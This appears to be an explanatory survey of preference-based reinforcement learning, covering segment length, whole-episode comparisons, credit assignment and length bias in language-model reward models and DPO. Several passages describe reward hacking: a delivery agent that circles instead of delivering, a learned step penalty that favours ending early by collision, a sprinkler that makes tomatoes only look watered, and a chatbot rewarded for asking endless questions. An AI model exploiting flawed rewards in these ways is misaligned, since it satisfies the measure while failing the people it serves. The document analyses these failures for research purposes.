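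Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on only one task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps with six labelling budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length grew with the budget, as the bound predicts.

They also compared SP3O with three methods that use preferences between whole episodes, on HalfCheetah and two other simulated robots. SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps. Two of the other methods compared 45 pairs of episodes per policy update, which showed the judge about as many steps as SP3O did. The third, ZPG, compared only 25 pairs. With the longest episodes, at least one version of SP3O beat all three methods on each robot.

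A program with access to the true rewards generated these preferences. To estimate what would happen after each segment, it used what actually happened next in the recording, whereas a person would have had to guess. The number of answers was also unrealistically large. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, the main experiment used 2,250 pairs per policy update and 50 simulated answers per pair, or more than 11 million answers over 100 updates.

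In a separate experiment, Assmus and colleagues trained the language model GPT-J to write less toxic text. SP3O compared individual sentences, while Online DPO and P3O compared entire continuations of a prompt. A toxicity classifier chose the better text, and the methods ignored pairs whose toxicity scores differed by less than 0.05. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O.

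When the researchers allowed 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods became slower. This experiment varied only the length of the whole text, and every segment was still a sentence. Toxicity also suits sentence-level judgements because a toxic sentence is usually recognisable on its own, whereas the soundness of an argument often depends on several sentences together.

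### Comparing long segments and training on single steps

Many methods compare long segments but then train the agent with a separate score for each step. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this makes credit assignment unreliable. If the comparisons show that the scores in a two-step segment add up to −2, the mistake could be in the first step, the second or both. In a small game, other comparisons would include the same steps in different combinations and show where the mistake was. A robot arm rarely repeats exactly the same movement, so how the total is divided between the steps depends more on how the neural network generalises.

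Their method, PAWS, learns a score for each step from the regret model but uses only the total for each segment when it trains the policy. The policy learns to copy recorded actions, and every action in a segment gets the same weight:

weight = e^(total score of the segment / λ)

The number λ determines how strongly the policy favours high-scoring segments. If λ is 1 and a segment's total is −2, both of its actions get a weight of 0.14, no matter how the network divides the −2 between them. A mistake in dividing the score therefore can't affect training, but a good action gets the same low weight as a bad one in the same segment.

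Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons of 64-step segments. A trained expert policy supplied the answers. Agents that used whole-segment scores succeeded 78% of the time on average with both network designs tested. With the same comparisons but single-step scores, the two designs succeeded 67% and 63% of the time.

The researchers then trained one of the networks on 64-step comparisons and shortened only the segments used to update the policy.

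| Segment length in policy updates | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

The comparisons were the same in every row, so the decline comes from scoring shorter stretches than those the network had learned to rank.

Another experiment varied the length of the compared segments while keeping the total number of steps about the same, for example by using 10,000 comparisons of 64-step segments or 20,000 of 32-step segments. Agents that used single-step scores did much worse as segments grew from 1 to about 16 steps, and did not recover at greater lengths. Performance was much more stable with whole-segment scores.

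This seems to contradict Knox and colleagues, who found that longer segments helped. But they used the same number of comparisons for every length, so longer segments came with more data. They also fitted only six weights, while Taranovic and colleagues trained neural networks on continuous movements, where dividing a score between steps is harder. The simulated expert could also judge a single action perfectly, which made very short segments look better than they would with people.

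The advantage of whole-segment scores also depends on the data. Taranovic and colleagues recorded four policies that differed in skill, so most segments were fairly good or fairly bad throughout. They expect single-step scores to work better when good and bad actions are mixed at random within a segment. In a smaller test, ten people each gave 50 answers for two of the tasks, and PAWS had the highest success rate on both, but the test did not compare segment lengths.

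### Rating segments one at a time

Some mathematical results on segment length come from a related problem in which people rate each segment separately instead of comparing two. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode of H steps into m equal segments. They measure how much reward the agent loses over many episodes because it is still learning the best policy. (This cumulative loss is usually called regret, but it is different from the regret of a segment.)

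In the binary case, the algorithm receives a thumbs up or down for each segment. The probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. Du and colleagues prove an upper limit on the cumulative loss that contains the factor

e^(H · r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. More segments make this factor shrink exponentially. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a nearly identical factor. The table shows its size with H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the values they used in their experiments.

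| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Largest possible sum | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The factor is so large for long segments because the logistic curve is almost flat at high totals. Segments with totals of 40 and 50 both get a thumbs up practically every time, so the ratings can't show which is better. Segments with totals of 0.4 and 0.5 get a thumbs up 60% and 62% of the time, a difference that enough ratings can reveal. In simulations with nine states and five actions, cumulative loss fell rapidly as the number of segments grew.

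Du and colleagues prove that if the algorithm instead receives the sum of the rewards in each segment, with some noise added, the best achievable cumulative loss hardly depends on the number of segments. Shorter segments give more observations, but each one covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out when the goal is to estimate the total for an episode. A single sum at the end of the episode is therefore almost as useful as a separate reward for every step, and requires far fewer ratings. Their simulation results were also consistent with this, but the simulations were very small, with three states and five actions.

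*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended both results to tasks with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. More segments again reduced the limit on cumulative loss exponentially when the feedback was a binary rating, but made little difference when it was the sum of rewards in each segment.

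They also asked whether an algorithm could do better by choosing where to cut each episode. For binary ratings, their bound on the loss was lowest when the segments were equal in length. The bound depends on a quantity that grows roughly as e^(length × r_max) for each segment, so one long segment can outweigh the benefit of several short ones. If r_max is 1, two five-step segments contribute about 300 in total, while a nine-step segment and a one-step segment together contribute about 8,100.

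This is consistent with the earlier finding that segments of unequal length can reveal the missing constant. A thumbs up depends on one segment's total reward, not the difference between two totals, so adding a constant to every reward changes the ratings even if all segments are equally long.

Because of the same distinction, the binary result only partly applies to comparisons. If two long segments have totals of 40 and 41, both get a thumbs up almost every time, but people who compare them choose the better one 73% of the time. A comparison becomes uninformative only when the difference between the totals is large. Longer segments can still cause this, because small differences add up. If one policy earns 0.1 more per step than another, people prefer its segments 62% of the time with five steps, but more than 99.99% with 100 steps.

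That calculation assumes that people become more certain as the difference between the totals grows. They may instead judge the average quality of a segment, in which case longer segments would not make them more certain. Assmus and colleagues made a similar assumption in their simulated judge for whole episodes, scaling its answers so that the same difference in average reward produced the same preference regardless of episode length.

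## Comparisons of whole episodes

A designer can avoid choosing a segment length by showing people complete episodes. The sum of reward over a complete episode is its return, so people who judge by summed reward compare the same quantity that the agent will later maximise. This solves several problems with short segments, provided the episodes really are complete, but each answer covers many more steps.

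### What complete episodes settle

Nothing follows a terminated episode, so people have no future to predict. The designer can also easily align the starts by beginning both episodes in the task's usual starting state. Knox and colleagues show that if actions also have predictable results, the regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions, so the designer doesn't need to know which model people follow.

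In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compared whole episodes so that the answers would depend less on a questionable model of human judgement. They accepted that this made credit assignment harder.

Comparing episodes of different lengths can also determine the missing constant, as it can for clips. The van's detour takes two more moves than its direct route, so the value of those moves can be inferred from people's answers. The designer doesn't need to add padding, because the agent collects no reward after either episode ends.

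This works only if people mind the extra moves, and duration neglect gives some reason to doubt that they do. Someone who asks only whether the van arrived will call the two routes a tie. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) compared AI agents on several families of benchmarks, to rank them and not to learn a reward. Judging by success alone produced a tie in about 75% of comparisons. Rules that favour whichever agent made the same progress sooner reduced this to about 35%. Telling people to prefer the quicker of two successes would similarly give the algorithm evidence about the worth of a step.

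Luck can still mislead comparisons of whole episodes. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives the example of a gamble that returns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. Its average is −1.1, so a safe option worth 0 is better. But the gamble has the better outcome in 90% of comparisons, so an agent that learns from the share of comparisons won will choose the gamble.

### Episodes that stop at a time limit

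When whole episodes are recorded, a time limit often cuts some of them short. For example, a van starts six moves from its destination, with plain road between, and the operator halts every run after ten moves. In one episode, the van wanders but arrives on its tenth move. In the other, it is still two moves away when the operator halts it.

| | Finished episode | Truncated episode |
|---|---|---|
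| Sum of reward | 41 | −10 |
| Value of the last state | 0 | 49 |
| Sum plus value of the last state | 41 | 39 |
| Regret | 4 | 6 |

People who judge by summed reward almost always choose the finished episode, while those who judge by regret, or who give the halted van credit for being close, choose it 88% of the time.

An algorithm that assumes summed reward will learn the wrong reward from the second group. The two episodes differ only in that one has an arrival where the other has a tenth move over plain road. To fit the 88%, the algorithm has to learn that arriving is worth 2 more than a plain-road move, when the true difference is 51. The pair also leaves the constant undetermined, because both episodes have ten steps.

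If the ten-move limit is a real delivery deadline, the halted van has failed and nothing of value lies beyond the end. The sums of 41 and −10 are then the right quantities to compare. The effect of a time limit therefore depends on whether it belongs to the task:

| What ends the episodes | Value beyond the end | What length shows about the worth of a step |
|---|---|---|
| The task terminates, sooner or later | None | Enough to determine the constant |
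| A fixed horizon that belongs to the task | None | Nothing, but the constant is harmless |
| A limit that does not belong to the task | Missing from the sum | Nothing, if both episodes reach the limit |

In every row, the compared episodes begin in the same state. When both reach an artificial limit, that is their only remaining advantage, and they are otherwise just long segments. Most of the tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used belong in the middle row. Episodes lasted 100 steps in a grid game and 192 in a simulation of pandemic policy, so the answers could not determine the constant and the agent did not need it.

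Judges may also disagree with the software about whether an episode has finished. Yu asked two language models to compare text descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. Their rankings were always right when only one craft had crashed. When one craft had come to rest and the other had reached the time limit, the rankings agreed with the true reward only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of those time-outs, the craft was already standing motionless on both legs, but the software withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The instructions said only that the craft should come to rest on the pad, so rating both attempts as landings was reasonable.

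### One answer for hundreds of steps

Under the summed-reward model, the answer to a comparison depends only on the two episodes' returns. Each answer therefore gives evidence about only one number, the difference between those returns, however long the episodes are.

Comparisons of whole episodes can provide little information about the rewards of individual steps. In each round of the pandemic simulation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sampled 79 episodes from each of two policies and compared every episode from one policy with every episode from the other. This gave 6,241 answers, but they depend on only 158 returns, so even without noise they could determine at most 157 independent differences between returns. The episodes contain more than 30,000 steps, so these differences are too few to determine a separate reward for each step. A neural network can still assign those rewards by giving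 similar steps similar rewards, but the learned reward then depends on which steps the network treats as similar.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Potential shaping changes the return of a complete episode by an amount that depends only on where the episode starts, so the change cancels when the compared episodes start in the same state. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the true rewards on the van's direct route, −1, −1 and +50, from rewards of 0, 0 and 0, as long as the detour's return is still 2 lower. Both versions lead to the same best policy.

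When data are limited, more dangerous reward functions can also fit the comparisons. If every good episode in the data shares an irrelevant feature, the algorithm can reward that feature instead of what made the episodes good. Episode length is a likely candidate because every step adds to it.

### When better episodes happen to be longer

In a variant of the delivery game, the van can deliver several parcels in one episode. Each parcel adds 10 to the return and each move subtracts 1. In each episode in the data, the van delivers either one parcel in six moves, for a return of 4, or two parcels in twelve moves, for a return of 8. People choose the two-parcel episode 98% of the time.

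The algorithm has to find a reward per move and a reward per parcel that explain this comparison. The second episode has six more moves and one more parcel than the first, so any pair of values fits if six times the reward per move plus the reward per parcel equals 4.

| Reward per move | Reward per parcel | One parcel, 6 moves | Two parcels, 12 moves | Circling for 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
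| −1 (true) | 10 | 4 | 8 | −20 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| +0.65 | 0.11 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

Gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at the reward in the last row. The episodes differ by six moves but only one parcel, so each update changes the reward per move six times as much as the reward per parcel. The learned reward fits the comparisons perfectly, but an agent trained on it drives in circles without delivering anything.

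If the longer episodes tend to be the worse ones, perhaps because lost vans drive around until they run out of fuel, the algorithm can instead learn a penalty for each move. It does this by attributing the worse result to the moves rather than to the failure to deliver. If the penalty is large enough, a van gets a higher total reward by ending the episode early by any means, including a collision.

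More data of the same kind won't help. The designer needs pairs in which length and quality do not vary together, such as one episode that delivers two parcels in twelve moves and another that delivers two in sixteen. Their returns are 8 and 4, and people prefer the shorter episode 98% of the time. That rate implies that the four extra moves total −4, so each move is worth −1. Combining this with the original pair shows that each parcel is worth 10.

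In many Atari games, a player who survives longer usually scores more. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) tested agents that were rewarded only for survival, receiving +1 for every step. They reached moderate to good scores on several games but failed to learn Enduro, a racing game, and Seaquest, a submarine game. They beat agents with a learned reward only on Pong, which suggests that the learned reward had captured more than episode length. But a good score on the games where the survival bonus worked well is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned what the player was trying to do.

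### Giving an episode's rank to its parts

Cutting episodes into segments after they have been ranked produces more training data from the same judgements. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called T-REX. The method starts from a few ranked episodes, 12 per game in the main Atari experiments. It then draws thousands of pairs of shorter segments from them and assumes that the segment from the higher-ranked episode is better.

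The assumption that a segment from a better episode is better than one from a worse episode is often wrong, since a good episode can contain bad stretches. Brown and colleagues reduced the errors by picking a segment at random from the worse episode, then an equally long one from the better episode that started at the same time step or later. This prevents comparisons between a late part of a bad episode and an early part of a good one, and it worked better than choosing both segments freely.

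The rule also lets the network fit the labels partly by giving higher rewards to whatever appears late in a game. Brown and colleagues say that the rule encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. This helps if later steps reflect more progress, as in a game with successive levels. In a task where an agent can get lost, late steps may just come from an agent that is lost.

T-REX also loses the information that whole episodes could have given about the constant, because the segments in each pair are equally long. Before training the agent, the researchers passed the learned rewards through a sigmoid, which maps each one to a value between 0 and 1, so surviving longer always added reward. This suits most Atari games but would be wrong for the delivery van.

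Agents trained with T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight games. On Q*bert, a puzzle game, the best demonstration scored 800 and the agent scored 32,346. The agent scored nothing on Hero, an adventure game. On Pong it slightly outscored the best demonstration, but the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss, which Brown and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With short segments, the agent scored no points on Enduro, so the researchers went back to whole episodes with many of the frames removed.

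### Rewards that depend on what came before

Adding up step rewards also assumes that the value of a step doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Over a whole episode this is often false. Reaching a locked treasure room is worth a lot to an agent with the key and nothing to an agent without it. If the state description includes only the agent's position, no per-step reward can express this difference.

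Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dealt with this by adding a memory h:

return = Σ R(s, a, h)

A recurrent neural network learns rewards from scores for whole episodes, along with a memory that it updates at every step. On a task with a key and a treasure, a model without memory predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the design that did best overall. The agent also received the memory as an input, since the right action depends on whether it has the key. A program supplied exact numerical scores, which contain much more information than a choice between two episodes.

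*Preference Transformer* (2023) used comparisons by real people. It let each step's reward depend on earlier steps and gave some steps more weight than others, so one critical event could decide a comparison. It solved control tasks that earlier methods had failed to solve. However, such a flexible model has even more ways to fit the same answers, so it relies more on varied data.

Researchers have continued both lines of work. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies ratings that give each whole episode one of several grades. Because the grade can depend on the entire episode, the best policy may also depend on what happened earlier in it. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) divides an episode's return among its steps, accounting for how the steps depend on each other. It treats each step's reward as uncertain,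 and a penalty on that uncertainty follows from the derivation. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained with these rewards learned from less experience and performed better in the end.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues narrow the possible rewards by starting from a hand-written reward function. In one of their tasks, an agent has to water tomatoes, but the hand-written function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered. When people prefer an episode of real watering to one at the sprinkler, their choice doesn't determine whether the algorithm should raise the rewards in the first or lower those in the second. The method tends to lower them, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something they shouldn't. It also leaves the rewards unchanged where they already rank a pair correctly. Across four tasks, it matched or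 outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch. The preference for lowering rewards would slow learning if the hand-written function had instead left out something good.

### Length and the scoring of replies

Two replies to the same prompt are whole episodes that start from the same point. Each usually ends when the language model produces an end marker, although a token limit can cut off a long reply. The two rarely have the same length, and the effect of the difference depends on whether the algorithm scores each reply as a whole or adds up scores for its tokens.

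*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a complete reply receives one reward. Length then affects the score only as a feature of the reply. If annotators tend to prefer longer replies, because these are often more thorough or just look it, the reward model learns to favour length.

This bias had a large effect on early chatbots. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Singhal and colleagues, who trained language models with a reward that depended only on length and got most of the improvement that a reward model trained on human preferences produced.

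Other methods do add up scores over tokens. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) train a policy directly from comparisons, much as Hejna and colleagues did. To compare two episodes, they multiply the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in each and predict the preference from the two products. If every action has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.125 for three steps and 0.031 for five. In its simplest form, the formula then predicts that people choose the shorter episode 80% of the time, regardless of what happens in either. This length bias disappears if all episodes are equally long.

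*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, is a common way to train language models from comparisons without a reward model. It reduces this problem by dividing each token's probability by its probability under a frozen copy of the language model from before training. The score of a reply is

score = Σ ln [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

where π is the language model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy. The difference between two scores, multiplied by a number β, goes into the logistic formula. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every reply scores 0 and length has no effect.

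The effect returns as the models diverge. If training has made every token in both replies 5% more likely, each token adds about 0.049, so a reply of 100 tokens scores 4.9 and one of 300 tokens scores 14.6. With β at 0.1, the formula predicts that people prefer the longer reply 73% of the time, although its tokens are no better than those in the shorter one. Training cannot raise every token's score at once, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. But it can raise the scores of tokens that continue a reply and lower the score of the marker that ends it.

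### Dividing by length

One remedy is to divide each reply's score by its number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, does this with β set to 5, because otherwise the gap between two scores partly reflects length instead of quality. In the example above, both replies would score 0.049 and the formula would predict a tie. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier version of the same formula and reports that it produced more concise replies and more stable training. *SteadyThought* (2026) describes another variant, SimPO, which drops the frozen copy. SimPO uses the average log-probability of a reply's tokens and requires the preferred reply to lead by a set margin.

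Averaging changes the objective, though. In the parcel example, the one-parcel episode returns 4 in six moves and the two-parcel episode returns 8 in twelve. Both average 0.67 per move, so a model that compares averages would predict a tie even though one return is twice the other. Similarly, a long reply that covers twice as much material as a short one at the same quality would have the same average.

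*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) suggests this may be one reason why adding length normalisation to its method significantly lowered scores on two tests of chatbot quality. The change also weakened the term that keeps the language model close to its frozen copy, so averaging may not be the only cause.

### Length bias now

Developers have known about length bias for years and often correct for it, sometimes too much. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordy version of the correct answer. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is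 wordy or not.

Wordiness affected how often all five reward models chose the correct answer. The oldest was far more likely to choose it when it was wordy, while several newer ones were less likely to. Developers had selected the newer models' training data to remove the preference for wordiness, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

*BA-DPO* (2026) found a similar reversal with comparisons by human annotators. Ordinary DPO made replies longer. One published correction removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but the resulting models tended to favour the shorter reply when two replies differed in length. A longer reply is sometimes better, so the right amount of correction is hard to determine, and counting every win for the longer reply as bias overstates the problem.

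Developers can also subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. This is a negative constant shift in a task where the agent chooses when to stop, so it creates an incentive to finish early, just as it does for the van. Li and colleagues observed this in training. Replies quickly became shorter and performance fell sharply at every penalty strength they tried. Their alternative divides the reward instead:

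adjusted reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length)

With α = 1, a successful reply of average length keeps half of its reward, and one twice that length keeps a third. A failed reply with R = 0 gets 0 at any length, so shortening it does not raise its reward. On a set of mathematics problems, this method scored 88.7 with replies of about 2,400 tokens, while training without length control scored 87.2 with replies of about 5,800 tokens. An earlier method that subtracts a length penalty from the reward for correct answers cut replies to 1,265 tokens at its stronger setting, but scored only 60.5.

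A length penalty may change other behaviour too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with penalties of 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. Its replies became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice results held steady. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in correct answers occurred without the penalty. The researchers explain that length and confidence both raised the score, so when the penalty stopped length from doing so, training relied more on confidence. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none had been published with enough evidence to rule out this effect.

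### Single turns and whole conversations

When a conversation has several turns, the designer can ask annotators to compare two replies at one point in it, or two whole conversations that started from the same request.

In the earlier example, a user doesn't say which country a contract is from. Annotators who compare single replies prefer asking for the country to guessing it only if they predict how the conversation will continue. If they compare whole conversations, they don't have to predict anything. The totals are 3 for asking and 1 for guessing, so they prefer the conversation with the question 88% of the time.

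But the label for the whole conversation doesn't show which reply earned the 3. It is consistent with rewards of 0 for the question and 3 for the answer, or 3 for the question and 0 for the answer. With the second pair, a language model trained on the total earns 3 for every further question it asks and gains nothing by answering. If helpful conversations in the data tend to have more turns, the algorithm can learn a bonus per turn, as it learned a bonus per move in the parcel example.

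Comparing single replies avoids this ambiguity, and at every turn both replies start from the same history. Two whole conversations share only the opening request. After that, users may respond differently, so one conversation can go better because its user was clearer.

Yu measured a similar trade-off in simulated control tasks. Yu's method runs eight episodes from the same starting state. At each step, it compares how well the episodes still running did from that step onwards, and it credits each action with the number of comparisons won minus the number lost. Applied to conversations, this would mean asking at every turn which one went better from there. Yu compared this method with one that compares only whole episodes. A program with access to the true rewards judged all the comparisons, and each average comes from ten runs.

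| Task | Comparisons from each step onwards | Comparisons of whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 262 | 102 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 1,310 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,564 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −126 |

Judging episodes from each step onwards worked much better than comparing whole episodes on LunarLander, the spacecraft task. On the other three tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In a fifth task, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, both methods always succeeded eventually, but the one that compared whole episodes learned 22% more slowly by Yu's measure. It also received far fewer answers, since eight episodes form only 28 pairs, while the other method could compare up to 28 pairs at every step. SP3O, which compares segments, also outperformed methods that compare whole episodes (see the previous section). None of these results comes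 from conversations.

Episodes diverge as they run, so a comparison late in an episode partly reflects the state each agent was already in. Yu corrected for this by training a second network to predict each comparison from the two states alone, then subtracting the prediction. This raised the score on HalfCheetah from 1,481 to 2,196. A designer who compares the later parts of two conversations would need a similar correction, because one user may already have what they need while the other is still explaining the problem.

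Another approach keeps the judgement on the whole task and adds information about the turns. *DRACO* (2026) trains language models on long tasks with many turns. It starts from a single score for the whole attempt and divides the credit among the turns using a list of criteria, each of which can refer to particular turns. Turns that meet more of their criteria receive more of the credit, and every token within a turn receives the same amount. A turn that no criterion mentions counts as average in quality. This resolves the ambiguity in the contract example if a criterion mentions the question or the answer, but how well the credit is divided depends on the quality of the criteria.

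Judging every step may be unnecessary. When Yu compared all pairs only at every tenth step, which took about a tenth of the answers, the basic method performed as well as before on both tasks tested. Comparing a single random pair for each episode at every step took slightly more answers than this and lowered the score on HalfCheetah by about a fifth.
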